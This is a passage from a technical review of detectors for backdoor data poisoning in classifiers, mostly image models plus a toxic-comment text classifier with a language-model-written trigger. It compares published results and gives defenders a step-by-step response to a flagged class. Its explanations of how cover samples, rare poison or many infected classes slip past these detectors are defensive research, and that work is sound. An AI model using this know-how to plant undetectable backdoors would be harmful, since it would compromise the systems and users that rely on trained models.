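In the original table, SCAn's entries for TaCT are dashes, which Yang and colleagues use when SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class correctly. Their averages count a dash as a failure and not as a missing run, since SCAn's detection rates on the five CIFAR-10 attacks it caught add up to 479.8, and dividing by all twelve attacks gives the published average of 40.0%. A dash could still mean that SCAn flagged no class or that it flagged the wrong one. The average false positive rate of 0% credited to SCAn is accurate only if it never flagged a wrong class.

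SCR caught the most poison on all three datasets, but with many false alarms. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 5.94% of the clean images, or about 2,900, so roughly three in four of the images it flagged were clean. Deleting the whole target class would remove all the poison, along with 10.2% of the clean images on CIFAR-10, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. SCR's false positive rates on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are about as high as these last two figures.

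On Tiny ImageNet, SCR flagged about 560 clean images. The target class has only 500 genuine members, so SCR must have flagged images in other classes too. Some of these classes may have been the ones with cover images, which contain two populations, one with the trigger and one without.

AGPD did much better than SCR on CIFAR-10, where it caught 95.2% of the poisoned images with almost no false alarms. But it caught none on CIFAR-100, and on Tiny ImageNet it flagged more than a third of all clean images. Plain Beatrix was weak throughout, and on CIFAR-100 it flagged poisoned images slightly less often than clean ones.

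### What each detector had to work with

Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, neither of which a real defender has. With 1,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, SPECTRE removed the 1,000 images it scored highest, and about 918 of them were poisoned. This shows that its scores separate TaCT's poison well within the right class, but not that SPECTRE can find that class.

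SPECTRE and FLARE needed no clean images. The other tests used 30 per class, or 300 on CIFAR-10, 3,000 on CIFAR-100 and 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet. Confusion training and the modified Beatrix also changed how the network was trained. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, Neural Cleanse used only the trained network and some clean images, activation clustering used only the suspect data, and SCAn used the suspect data and 1,000 clean images.

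Both groups compared their own method with others. Tang and colleagues designed both the attack and the detector that performed best. Yang and colleagues chose the settings for the methods they compared with SCR, including the number of clean images, and SCR needs few such images.

### Other attacks in the benchmark

Yang and colleagues count a detector as failing if it catches less than 80% of the poison. In the table, this standard applies to the attacks other than TaCT, including small patches, blended patterns, slight warping and clean-label attacks.

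| Detector | CIFAR-10 (11 attacks) | CIFAR-100 (8 attacks) | Tiny ImageNet (8 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Confusion training | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| SPECTRE, with the same extra information | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| SCAn | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| PSBD | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| AGPD | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Beatrix with sharpness-aware training | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Beatrix | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| FLARE | 4 | 5 | 3 |

These counts don't take false alarms into account. AGPD flagged at least a third of the clean images in three of its five successes on Tiny ImageNet, and Beatrix flagged half of the clean images in one of its four successes.

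Two of the other attacks also use cover samples. WaNet warps the image slightly, and Adap-Blend blends in a faint pattern and varies which parts of it each image receives. Both triggers are meant to work on images from any class. SCAn found WaNet's target class on all three datasets but never found Adap-Blend's. Beatrix caught 40.8% of Adap-Blend's poison on CIFAR-10, 13.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.0% on Tiny ImageNet, which is about as bad as its results on TaCT. These failures can therefore happen without a source-specific trigger, and cover samples don't always cause them.

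### Changing how the network learns

*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* tested Beatrix against TaCT on CIFAR-10, with 5% poison and 250 clean images per class. Sharpness-aware training raised Beatrix's true positive rate from 13.4% to 100% and lowered its false positive rate from 5.0% to 2.6%. At each step, this training method moves the network's weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error most, then updates the original weights using the gradient at that point.

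The study's explanation is that sharpness-aware training makes the network respond more strongly to the trigger. It measured how much each neuron's activation changes when the trigger is added to a clean image, and averaged this change over the two most responsive neurons. Across several attacks, detectors and poisoning rates, this average had a correlation of 0.71 with how well the detectors separated poisoned from clean images. Sharpness-aware training increased the change in the most responsive neurons and could reduce it in the others.

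Sharpness-aware training also spread out the features of clean images, which makes detection harder. The study therefore used a covariance matrix, estimated from the clean references and from suspect images that look clean, to rescale the features before running the detector, Beatrix. On an attack that blends a fixed pattern into each image, Beatrix caught 5.0% of the poisoned images by itself, 27.1% with rescaling, 79.8% with sharpness-aware training and 99.8% with both.

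Yang and colleagues also found that the modified Beatrix caught more of the TaCT poison, by 44 to 45 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet but only 14 on CIFAR-100. Only the study that proposed the method reported a near-perfect result on TaCT. The results for plain Beatrix also differ between the two studies. It caught a smaller share of the poison in the study with more poison and more clean images, and the differences between the settings do not obviously explain this.

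*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes confusion training, which takes a network trained on the suspect data and continues training it on two kinds of batches. One kind comes from the suspect data. The other consists of clean reference images with random wrong labels and is given 19 times the weight. The wrong labels change at every step, so the network cannot memorise them and gradually loses the link between ordinary content and labels. The link between the trigger and the target class survives because the reference images do not contain the trigger.

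They repeat this for six rounds, and after each round but the last they select the suspect images that the network fits best for the next round. They then look for the target class with a likelihood-ratio test:

1. Take the features of all images in a class and keep the two directions with the greatest spread.
2. Divide the images into those whose label the network still predicts and those whose label it no longer predicts.
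3. Fit one normal distribution to the whole class, and a separate one to each group.
4. Divide the likelihood under the two separate distributions by the likelihood under the single one, and take the geometric mean of this ratio per image.
5. Treat the class as a possible target if the result is above 2.

In a possible target class, they flag every image whose label the network still predicts.

This test divides each class according to the network's predictions, whereas SCAn searches for the division that best separates the class. An ordinary class should therefore score close to 1 unless the images that the network still fits differ from the rest in some other way. The test also judges each class separately, so it does not require most classes to be clean.

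The threshold of 2 is hard to reach. In the earlier example with two features and 10% poison, separating the groups reduces the variance along the narrow axis from 0.61 to 0.25. The ratio per image is √(0.61/0.25), or about 1.56, so the test would miss the class. The test relies on confusion training to push the two groups much farther apart first.

Using confusion training, Qi and colleagues caught 100% of the TaCT poison on CIFAR-10 with 1.5% false positives, and 98.5% on GTSRB with 2.4%. TaCT ought to be difficult for this method, because its trigger works only together with the content of the source class, and confusion training disrupts the network's use of content. Qi and colleagues suggest that the network can still fit poisoned images because they always lie outside the distribution of clean data.

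These results are based on 2,000 clean images. With 250, the method still caught all the poison on CIFAR-10, but its false positive rate rose to 16.8%. The full procedure takes about twice as long as training one network.

### Why SCAn's results conflict

Four groups have tested SCAn on TaCT with CIFAR-10, and two found that it failed. The poisoned shares in the table are calculated assuming that all 5,000 genuine members of the target class remain.

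| Evaluation | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Clean images | Network | SCAn's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 17% | 1,000 | Plain convolutional network | 99.5% of infected classes found, no false alarms |
| *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection* | 2,500 | 33% | 2,500 | ResNet-18 | 100% of poison caught, 0% false positives |
| Qi and colleagues | 150 | 3% | 2,000 | ResNet-18 | 0% of poison caught, 1.6% false positives |
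| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 | 17% | 300 | ResNet-18 | Class not identified |

Several settings differ at once between the successes and the failures, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

The most obvious explanation for SCAn's failure in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test is the small number of clean images. The test used 300, fewer than the 512 features, so SCAn's covariance matrix is singular. SCAn also missed six other attacks in this test, including an ordinary patch trigger at a 1% poisoning rate. Qi and colleagues used the same dataset and architecture but 2,000 clean images, and SCAn caught all the poison from a patch trigger at a 0.3% rate. They also lowered SCAn's threshold from e² to e, so the number of clean images may not explain the whole difference.

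The other misses are harder to explain by a shortage of clean reference images. Yang and colleagues gave SCAn 3,000 clean images on CIFAR-100 and 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet, well above the 1,000 that Tang and colleagues used, and it still failed to identify TaCT's target class. Qi and colleagues gave it 2,000, which were not enough for TaCT either.

The share of the target class that is poisoned probably matters as well. Yang and colleagues' benchmark has 30 combinations of attack and dataset. SCAn identified the target class in 13 of the 15 combinations where poison made up at least half of the class, 3 of the 5 where it made up between 33% and 38%, and only 1 of the 10 where the share was smaller. But eight of those ten were on CIFAR-10, where SCAn also had the fewest clean images.

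The formula for J predicts this pattern. On CIFAR-10, separating the poison raises J more than splitting the clean images in half only if the Mahalanobis distance between the two groups is at least 1.7 for 2,500 poisoned images, 2.1 for 1,000 and 4.7 for 150. SCAn therefore had a much harder task with Qi and colleagues' attack than with the others. Yet it caught at least 93% of the poison from five attacks without cover samples at the same poisoning rate, so the small amount of poison cannot fully explain the result. Perhaps those attacks moved the poison far enough from the clean images to make up for its rarity, while TaCT did not.

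The small classes in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet add another difficulty. TaCT's target class on CIFAR-100 has about 750 images. With 512 features, the widest direction in a clean class of that size appears, by chance, to have about 3.3 times its true variance. SCAn's loop can follow this chance direction instead of the poison.

The network may also matter. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), SCAn removed all 150 TaCT images from CIFAR-10, but in Qi and colleagues' later test it missed all 150. The earlier network was a ResNet-20, which has 270,000 parameters instead of ResNet-18's 11.2 million. Its feature vectors have 64 numbers instead of 512, which makes the covariance matrix much easier to estimate.

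Data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images, could also change the features. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability* found that TaCT's poisoned images still formed a visibly separate group when the network was trained with standard augmentation. If augmentation increases the separation, it should help SCAn, so it is a poor explanation for the failures. But augmentation might explain why some other detectors did better in later tests than in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

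### Clustering and spectral signatures on TaCT

Activation clustering is one of those detectors. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection* found that it caught all of TaCT's poisoned images and flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. Qi and colleagues found that it caught none on the same dataset with 0.3% poison. On GTSRB with 0.5% poison, they found that it caught 99.5% of the poisoned images and flagged 9.6% of the clean ones.

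The disagreement comes partly from different rules for judging the clusters. Tang and colleagues judged whole classes by silhouette score. Qi and colleagues removed any cluster that contained less than 35% of its class. This rule can work even when the silhouette score does not distinguish the target class from the rest.

Tang and colleagues argue against the spectral signatures method, and measurements partly support them. On CIFAR-10, the method caught 42.3% of TaCT's poisoned samples in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection*. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, it caught 25.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 percentage points over three runs. After they retrained the network on the remaining data, the trigger still worked 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.6% without a defence.

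On GTSRB, however, it caught 98.7% of the poison, and after retraining the trigger worked on only 0.2% of images. The poison probably made up a larger share of its class there. In a class of average size, 0.5% of the dataset is about 18% of the images, compared with 3% on CIFAR-10.

This success meant discarding 25.3% of the clean data. Spectral signatures does not identify which class is poisoned, so Qi and colleagues removed 1.5 times the number of poisoned images from each of the 43 classes, up to half of the class.

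SPECTRE had the opposite results, catching all of TaCT's poison on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB when it wasn't given the target class. It removes images only from the half of the classes that look most suspicious, so it may have left out the target class on GTSRB. Yang and colleagues supplied the target class, which would hide this kind of failure.

Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack, which used 150 cover images from only two classes, may not have been fully source-specific. SentiNet, a detector that pastes the suspected trigger onto other images to see whether their predictions change, caught all the poison when they gave it the trigger's location. Neural Cleanse also reduced the attack's success rate from 99.6% to 4.0%. Both methods depend on a trigger that works on many kinds of image, and neither was useful in Tang and colleagues' experiments with more cover images. Describing an attack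 as "one source class" does not guarantee that its trigger fails on other classes, so it helps to check how often it works on them before comparing results.

### Claims that survive both evaluations

SCAn is the only detector that both Tang et al. and Yang et al. tested on TaCT, and the two groups disagree about it. The claims that remain supported are therefore mostly about the attack.

Some tests can still separate out the poison when the training data includes cover samples. SCAn found it in one evaluation, and SPECTRE's scores, confusion training and SCR found most of it in the other.

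A detector's results on source-agnostic triggers are a poor guide to its results on source-specific ones. In Tang and colleagues' tests, activation clustering was almost perfect on source-agnostic triggers but flagged most clean classes under TaCT, a source-specific attack. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, PSBD caught 93.8% of the poison from a patch trigger but only 9.0% from TaCT. The second comparison is weaker because the patch attack used five times as much poison.

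The evidence does not show that SCAn reliably detects source-specific poisoning. It can do so with enough poison in the class and enough clean data, but neither Tang and colleagues' experiments nor the later ones establish how much is enough. SCAn's positive results are more reliable than its negative ones. Tang and colleagues found almost no false alarms, and in Yang and colleagues' benchmark SCAn flagged practically no clean images in any of the 17 cases where it identified the right class. A defender should therefore take a flagged class seriously, but cannot assume that an unflagged class is free of source-specific poison.

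SCR's high detection rates on TaCT so far come only from its developers' own evaluation. Two groups have reported good results for confusion training, which caught at least 82.7% of TaCT's poison in all five of their tests on image datasets with default settings. However, it caught none of Adap-Blend's poison on CIFAR-10 in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, so it does not work against every attack that uses cover samples.

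## Reading a flagged class: false alarms, missed classes and what to do next

SCAn, Beatrix and SCR flag a class when its statistic lies far from the median over all classes. This can happen to a clean class that contains two natural groups. A poisoned class can be missed when many other classes are also poisoned, when there are too few classes to compare, when the reference data is contaminated, or when poisoned samples are very rare.

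### Clean classes with two natural groups

The MegaFace classes that mixed baby and adult photographs of one person were correctly labelled, but each held two populations. Tang and colleagues suggest that the high scores of such classes could help find difficult examples for evaluating a network.

The infected classes typically had an anomaly index orders of magnitude above that of clean classes, so an index of 9 is more likely than an index of 900 to come from a natural subgroup. But a low index does not rule out poison, because a small amount of poison also produces one.

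The number of false alarms also grows with the number of classes. MegaFace has 647,608 classes, so if one clean class in 10,000 exceeded the threshold, SCAn would raise about 65 false alarms. On such a dataset it makes more sense to inspect the classes in ranked order, starting from the top. The classes average six images each, so looking through a class takes seconds.

Clean references can help distinguish a natural subgroup from poison, because only the natural subgroup should appear among them. If a natural subgroup makes up 10% of a class, the chance that 30 randomly drawn references include none of it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so finding no references in a subgroup of that size is fairly strong evidence of poison. For a subgroup of 5%, the chance rises to 21%, and the absence of references is only weak evidence. The check fails if the references come from a different source than the class,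 for example if every trusted photograph of a person shows them as an adult.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* did not test how Beatrix scores a clean class with two groups. Its experiment with randomly changed colours was not such a test, because it altered the references.

### Many poisoned classes

The median describes a clean class only while most classes are clean, and the comparison gets weaker well before half the classes are infected. Suppose a dataset has 43 classes of 1,000 images each. The clean classes' J values follow a bell curve with a mean of 637 and a standard deviation of 30, and every infected class has a J of 1,440, as in the earlier example.

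| Infected classes out of 43 | Median J | Scaled MAD | Index of an infected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 638 | 31 | 26 |
| 8 | 646 | 40 | 20 |
| 15 | 659 | 67 | 12 |
| 19 | 675 | 112 | 6.8 |
| 21 | 697 | 178 | 4.2 |

The infected classes have the same J in every row, but their index falls below SCAn's threshold of 7.39 when there are 19 of them. With 22, the median is the J of an infected class. As more classes are infected, the clean classes gradually become the outliers.

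This problem is visible in the raw values even when the index does not show it. The classes form two clumps in a histogram of J, and the MAD is several times larger than chance would produce. A defender should therefore always look at the raw statistics of all classes, not only the flagged ones.

In the example, eight infected classes barely weaken the comparison, so something else probably caused the misses that Tang and colleagues saw on GTSRB with eight triggers and 1% clean data. One possible cause is the covariance matrix, since 1% of GTSRB leaves only 349 degrees of freedom for 512 features. More clean data did solve the problem, even with 21 infected classes.

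Tang and colleagues argue that an attacker who targets more than half of the classes reveals the attack. On ILSVRC2012, targeting that many classes lowered the network's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the trigger's success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%. But a defender will notice the lost accuracy only if they know what accuracy to expect, and a trigger that works more than half the time is still dangerous.

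*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* tested the extreme case, an all-to-all attack, in which every class is a target and triggered images of each class receive the label of the next. Beatrix's anomaly index no longer worked, because no class was unusual. But its raw statistic R was much higher for most infected classes than for clean classes in networks with a single target. The result was similar when eight triggers targeted different classes of CIFAR-10.

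To use the raw statistic, a defender needs to know what R looks like in clean classes. The natural source is a known clean network with the same architecture, similar data and the same kernel settings. The clean reference images cannot replace this network, because with 30 images per class and a 5% threshold, Beatrix would flag only one or two per class, too few to form a second group. For SCAn, the parametric bootstrap provides a baseline without another network, and confusion training needs no comparison between classes.

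### Few classes

With only ten classes, the median and MAD can change a lot when one or two values move. Suppose nine clean classes have J values of 600, 612, 625, 631, 637, 642, 650, 661 and 680, and the target class has a J value of 900. The median is 639.5 and the scaled MAD is 26.7. The target class's index is then 260.5/26.7, or 9.8, so SCAn flags it.

Suppose the defender retrains the network from another random seed. The third class falls from 625 to 605, the seventh rises from 650 to 668, and the others stay the same. The scaled MAD grows to 41.5 and the target class's index drops to 6.3, below the threshold, even though the target class did not change and the two clean classes moved by only about 3%.

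A defender can detect this instability without retraining by leaving out the other classes one at a time. In the first network, the target class's index ranges from 7.4 to 13.6, depending on which class is left out. A verdict that depends on a single clean class is not reliable.

Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, calculated how many corrupted values the median and MAD can withstand without being pushed arbitrarily far. With ten values, the limit is four, or 40%, rather than the 50% for large samples. Corrupted values within this limit can still shift the estimates enough to hide an attack. If the attacker in the first example also raises the three highest clean classes to 900, all four infected classes get an index of 5.2, and SCAn misses every one.

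The MAD also tends to be too small in small samples, which raises the index. Park and colleagues fitted correction formulas to samples of more than 100 values. Extrapolating these formulas to ten values suggests that the scaled MAD is about 8% too low on average. Its random error is a bigger problem, typically about 37% with ten classes and 18% with 43, according to large-sample theory for bell-shaped data.

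Beatrix's false alarms fit this pattern. In the experiments with sample-specific triggers, it flagged 2 of 90 clean classes on CIFAR-10 (2.2%) and 6 of 1,806 on GTSRB (0.3%). Two false alarms on CIFAR-10 are too few to prove that the number of classes caused the difference.

With two classes, the index cannot show whether either one is poisoned. The median of two values lies halfway between them, so both values are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Each class therefore has an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however far apart the two values are.

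A defender can still compare the two raw statistics. Tang and colleagues did this on a dataset of dogs and fish after adding 70 poisoned images to the dog class, and the dog class had a far higher J. This comparison can show which class is more suspicious, but not whether either is poisoned.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, propose a test that examines the trained network with a small set of clean images and needs no comparison between classes. For each image, the defender finds the smallest change that makes the network switch to the other class, then applies the same change to the other images of the original class. Expected transferability (ET), the test statistic, is the average share of those images that also switch.

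In a clean network, the smallest change usually suits one image and fails on most others. In a backdoored network, the trigger itself can be a small change that works on nearly all of them. Xiang and colleagues proved that

ET = ½ + ½(P_MT − P_NT)

where P_MT is the probability that two images' changes both work on the other image, and P_NT is the probability that neither does. If the changes work both ways for 10% of pairs and neither way for 70%, ET is 0.2. The test reports a backdoor when ET exceeds ½, which happens exactly when P_MT is larger than P_NT.

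The threshold of ½ is the same for every dataset and does not depend on how many classes are infected, so the test also suits attacks with several target classes. It assumes that small changes rarely transfer between images in clean networks, which is usually true but not guaranteed. It should miss sample-specific triggers, which are designed not to transfer between images. It does not identify the poisoned training images.

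### Speech, text and tables

Tang and colleagues evaluated SCAn only on images, and Yang and colleagues used three image datasets for SCR. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* also tested Beatrix on speech and text:

| Data | Trigger | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of ten spoken words | Noise lasting 0.05 seconds | 77.5% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | Letters replaced by lookalike characters | 89.8% |
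| Online comments, toxic or not | A closing sentence written by a language model | 75.2% |

Beatrix also identified the infected class in the speech network. The comment dataset has only two classes, so the paper reports scores for individual comments and no class-level test.

At these rates, if 2% of the 29,205 training comments had a closing sentence as a trigger, Beatrix would catch about 440 of the 584 poisoned comments but also flag about 1,430 clean ones. Roughly three in four flagged comments would be clean.

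*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) reports that Beatrix failed completely against the paper's attack on tabular data, such as census and banking records. In tests on three kinds of network and five datasets, the target class's index never came near the threshold.

Four of the five datasets have only two classes, however, so Beatrix could not have flagged anything in them. Any two unequal numbers produce an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whose logarithm is −0.39. That is the logarithm in 11 of the 12 two-class results. In the twelfth, the underlying statistic was almost zero. Tajalli and colleagues instead interpret the repeated −0.39 as a sign that the poisoned data lies close to the median. Most of their Neural Cleanse scores on these datasets are also about 0.67, for both clean and poisoned networks.

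The fifth dataset, which describes seven types of forest cover, is a real test of Beatrix. The target class had an index of 0.67, 0.96 and 1.12 in the three networks, so Beatrix missed the attack in all three. Poison made up only about 4% of the target class, which makes the attack hard to detect. These results are a reason for caution with tabular data, but the evidence is weaker than the fifteen failures in the original table suggest.

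### From a flag to a decision

Once a test has flagged a class, the defender can proceed as follows:

1. **Check the comparison.** Look at the raw statistics of all classes. Make sure that the flagged class lies above the median, that its size is not unusual, and that the flag does not depend on one other class.
2. **Inspect the suspicious subgroup.** This is normally the smaller one, but heavy poisoning can outnumber the genuine images, so the share of clean references in each subgroup is a safer guide. If a tenth of a subgroup is poisoned, 30 randomly chosen images include at least one poisoned image 96% of the time. Sorting the images by score should reveal poison sooner.
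3. **Compare content with label.** A stop sign under the label "speed limit" is wrong whether or not a trigger is visible.
4. **Repeat with another seed and another layer.** Compare which images end up in the subgroup, because the scores themselves differ between networks. If two runs each picked 100 of 1,000 images at random, they would share about ten. A real subgroup should recur almost intact, whether it is natural or poisoned.
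5. **Remove the subgroup or the class.** Removing the subgroup is enough if it contains nearly all the poison. If the poison is spread through both subgroups, it is safer to remove the whole class and replace it with trusted images.
6. **Retrain from scratch and measure again.** Run the test on the new network, and check its accuracy on the affected class as well as overall.

The inspection can lead to several conclusions:

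| What the subgroup contains | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Images of other classes with a common pattern | Mislabelled poison | Remove them |
| Images of other classes without a visible pattern | Labelling errors or an invisible trigger | Remove them |
| Correctly labelled images with an odd pattern | Clean-label poison or cover samples | Look for the pattern in other classes first |
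| Correctly labelled images similar to some references | Natural subgroup | Keep them |
| Different images in every run | Chance division | Keep them |

Deleting cover samples can be risky because they limit the backdoor to its source class. If the defender deletes them but misses the mislabelled images in the target class, the retrained network may respond to the trigger on many more kinds of image.

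A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure its success rate directly, but can use the removed images as a test set. If they were mislabelled poison, a repaired network should assign most of them to the classes they show. If it still gives them the target label, enough poison probably remains in the training data to keep the backdoor working. This check does not help with clean-label poison, because the target label is correct for those images.

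Yang and colleagues knew the triggers, so they could measure the effect of removal directly. They deleted every image that SCR flagged, retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch, and averaged the results over all attacks on each dataset. For comparison, they also trained models after removing exactly the poisoned images, after removing as many random images from each class as SCR had removed, and on the original data without poison. Each cell gives the trigger's success rate and then the accuracy on clean images of the target class.

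| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| After removing what SCR flagged | 0.5% / 93.0% | 0.1% / 86.3% | 0.1% / 85.8% |
| After removing exactly the poison | 1.1% / 95.3% | 0.2% / 89.9% | 1.1% / 88.2% |
| After removing random images | 93.6% / 92.6% | 66.5% / 74.8% | 59.6% / 67.6% |
| Original data without poison | – / 92.8% | – / 87.0% | – / 82.0% |

Removing the flagged images almost eliminated the backdoor, while removing the same number of random images left it working most of the time. The backdoor succeeded slightly less often after SCR than after perfect removal, possibly because SCR also deleted many genuine images of the target class and so made the retrained network less likely to predict that class. The lower success rate does not mean that SCR removed more poison.

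Losing genuine images lowered accuracy on the target class by 2 to 4 percentage points compared with perfect removal. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this drop, since it stayed within 0.4 points of the results for both perfect removal and the original data. The comparison with the original data is less informative for a single class because Tiny ImageNet has only 50 test images per class. The difference between 82.0% and 85.8% is about two images.

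If the poison was mislabelled, the defender can recover some of the clean images that were removed. Once the retrained network passes the checks, the defender can use it to classify the removed images and restore those whose labels match its predictions. This step would also restore clean-label poison, because its labels are correct.
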